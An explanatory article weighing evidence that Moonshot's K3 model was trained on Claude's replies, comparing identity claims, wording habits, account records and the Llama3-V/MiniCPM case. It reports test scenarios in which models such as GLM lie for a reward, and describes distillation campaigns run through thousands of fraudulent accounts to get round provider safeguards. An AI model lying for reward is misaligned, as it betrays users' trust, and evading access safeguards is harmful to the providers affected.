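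Claude may also have written some of the replies, if Moonshot was forwarding some requests to it that week. "I am Claude" would then have been true in those replies, and the claims would have stopped when the forwarding did. Anthropic says the forwarding it measured lasted ten days, but gives no dates. Forwarding cannot easily explain the identifiers, however, because Claude does not produce them.

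Someone with a copy of K3's weights could test this by asking the same questions without Moonshot's software in between. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. If a private copy of the original version still called itself Claude, the cause could not be routing or a hidden instruction. The Insider suggested that publication might clarify where K3 came from, but it could do so only partly, because Claude's weights would still be secret and a model distilled from Claude need not share them.

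### Manner and character

Berczi and Kim tested whether models that identify as Claude also behave like it. They gave seven models a one-line instruction, such as "You are Claude", and compared the results with those they got without an instruction. The most interesting comparison was between K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, because users had reported both models calling themselves Claude.

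GLM called itself GLM in all ten replies when it had no instruction. When it was told that it was Claude, the share of its answers on six politically sensitive subjects that were free of Chinese censorship rose from 17% to 85%. In scenarios that offered it a reward for lying, such as a job for claiming to have read a document, it lied 22% of the time, down from 63–69%.

Most of this change did not depend on Claude's name. When the instructions placed GLM's developer in the West, 62% to 81% of its answers were uncensored. Calling it a helpful assistant, ChatGPT or even GLM reduced lying to between 20% and 40%, and giving it only the date reduced lying to 43%. These results favour instructed imitation, in which GLM acts the way it has learned such assistants act, but provide little evidence about whether Zhipu trained it on Claude's replies.

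K3 lied in about 1% of replies with or without the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever lied in these scenarios either, but the same was true of GPT-5.2. K3's answers to personality questionnaires were statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet's on seven of eight measures, but GLM's matched almost as well. Developers everywhere train assistants to be honest and agreeable, which explains these similarities without any contact between the companies.

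Habits of wording should be more distinctive, because developers have less reason to train for them. For four such habits, Berczi and Kim measured the share of replies to the scenarios about lying that contained each one:

| Model | A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | A long dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
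| GLM | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| K3 | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| K3 as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

GLM took on some of Sonnet's habits when told it was Claude, but it also used "I appreciate" and long dashes far more than Sonnet did. Berczi and Kim conclude that GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. GLM could have learned it from Claude's replies, perhaps from older versions, or from public text.

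K3 used Sonnet's honesty preface about an eighth as often as Sonnet, and its use of dashes matched GPT-5.2's. Both findings count against the idea that K3 is Claude under another name. Berczi and Kim suggest that any Claude material in K3's training had merged into its one default character. Their results also fit the simpler possibility that K3's training contained too little Claude material to affect its manner.

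The comparison is also weaker evidence against distillation than the table suggests. Berczi and Kim chose the four habits by hand and call the analysis exploratory. They compared K3 with a Sonnet model, while Anthropic says that Moonshot mainly used Opus. Anthropic also describes a campaign to collect reasoning, code and tool use. A student model resembles its teacher most on the subjects it learned from the teacher, so questions about lying to a hiring manager are a poor test for distillation.

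### Account records

The case for distillation depends more on account records than on K3's outputs. In February, Anthropic said it had used network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata to attribute the campaigns to particular laboratories. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

The September report alleges that Moonshot sent the almost 300,000 forwarded requests, mostly to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If this is correct, Claude generated some of the replies attributed to Kimi, and training on the saved replies could have made Kimi's later replies similar to Claude's.

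The records are more direct evidence than behavioural similarity because they concern the collection of the replies. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has published only a summary of them. A false claim on this scale would be risky for Anthropic, since a court or regulator could demand the original records. Outsiders still cannot check how Anthropic connected the accounts to Moonshot.

Collecting replies also doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it says only that Moonshot used the material to train "its models", without naming K3. The 3.4 million exchanges reported in February came early enough to have influenced K3, but some of the 23 million from May to July may have come too late.

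Timing matters even more for OpenAI's accusation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, less than three weeks before K3's release. The heaviest activity came on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Those requests cannot explain what K3 could do when it was released on 16 July. OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded, and was not sure that one group was behind them all. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, adds that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. At most, OpenAI's statement supports a claim that Moonshot's associates were trying to distil the company's models in July, which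 might be relevant to K3's successors.

### The claim about Fable

Kratsios named Fable specifically, but the public evidence for that part of his accusation is poor. Fable had been available only briefly when K3 came out. Pretraining a model as large as K3 takes months, so Fable's replies could hardly have made up much of the pretraining data. They could have been part of the fine-tuning data, since fine-tuning takes much less time.

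The other evidence points to older models. The identifier that K3 reproduced belongs to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anthropic reported in September that the campaigns it attributed to Chinese laboratories since February targeted Opus-class models. It described only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which wanted the model's computer security skills and gave up because of its safeguards.

The US government may have unpublished information, and Anthropic did not claim to list every attempt. But Anthropic had an obvious reason to report a successful Moonshot campaign against its best public model, and it reported one against Opus instead. K3 may have learned from Claude without learning from Fable.

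### Learning from Claude and owing it K3's ability

The self-identification, the identifiers and the account records each support the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on some of Claude's replies, and together they make it more likely than not. They provide little evidence about whether K3 owes its ability to Claude. Tülu 3 showed that a tiny share of the training prompts can shape what a model says about identity, so K3 might have learned the wrong name from even a small amount of Claude's text.

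The AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Braden Hancock doubted the accusations against K3. Shen reported that other researchers also thought evidence for distillation was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

K3's test results give the doubters a good argument. K3 mostly beat Opus 4.8, which a student that only copied Opus 4.8 would be unlikely to do. At least some of K3's ability probably came from somewhere else, unless Fable or another stronger model was also a teacher.

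Distillation can still help a model that later overtakes its teacher. Much of the recent progress in coding and reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful methods more likely. If the model never succeeds at a task, training has nothing to reinforce. A modest number of a teacher's solutions can help it start succeeding. It then learns mainly from its own attempts, and the quality and variety of the tasks matter more than the teacher's solutions. On this account, Claude's replies would have saved Moonshot time without supplying most of K3's ability.

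The number of exchanges does not settle the dispute, because 23 million is a small amount of text for pretraining but a very large amount for fine-tuning. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, only about 2% of what Meta used to pretrain the much smaller Llama 2. But 23 million is also about 24 times the number of prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Its report gives no figures for this, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Business Times cites people familiar with the companies who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. If so, both companies had been benefiting from distillation, which gives Anthropic's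 claim some indirect support.

That does not mean a model owes most of its ability to another company. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation was widespread. But its report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says the technique cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Only Moonshot has the data to measure Claude's contribution, which would require training K3 again without Claude's replies and comparing the two versions.

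### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

A 2024 dispute had a much clearer outcome. In late May, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team posted its evidence in a Hugging Face discussion titled *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*.

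The best evidence concerned the ability of the team's model to read Chinese characters written on bamboo strips during the Warring States period, over 2,200 years ago. The team had never announced this ability, and had labelled the training images itself, from recent scans that it had not yet published.

It gave about 1,000 such images to several models built on Llama 3 and counted how often each pair gave exactly the same reading. Llama3-V and MiniCPM's model agreed on 87% of the images, while no other pair agreed on any, presumably because the other models could not read the script. Shared public text could not explain the match, since the images were not public. Distillation was also unlikely, because someone would first have had to know about the ability and find suitable images to collect replies about.

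The models' errors also matched. MiniCPM's model misread 236 images and Llama3-V misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If their errors were independent, that overlap would have been only about 46. Some characters are harder to read than others, which could explain part of the overlap. But the figures also imply that the models often gave the same wrong reading. If there were exactly 1,000 images, both models were right on 752, so to agree on 870 they must have given the same wrong reading of about 118 others.

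Llama3-V's weights ran correctly in MiniCPM's code once someone had renamed the parameters. This showed that the two models had the same design, which separately trained models can also have. A user suggested a more telling test, which was to add random noise to MiniCPM's weights. The altered copy scored almost the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo characters. IT Services Circle's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* mentions later evidence that the two models' weights were similar. All of this favours the view that Llama3-V was derived from MiniCPM, with small changes to the weights that may have been meant to disguise this.

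Llama3-V's developers first said they had taken their tokeniser from an earlier MiniCPM model. But that model's tokeniser was different, and Llama3-V's included special tokens that MiniCPM had defined for its newer model. The two Stanford students then conceded that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, as the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports.

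The students apologised and withdrew the model. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) describes this as an admission of plagiarism, but the students admitted only that they had failed to verify the model's originality. They said that a third team member had written the code and that they had not known about the earlier work. They did not explain why the weights were so similar.

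Nobody has published comparable evidence about K3. Such evidence would have to be an ability or a set of errors that K3 shares with Claude but other strong models lack, and that Claude acquired from data Anthropic never released. Claude's dated identifiers come closest, but they appear in public code.
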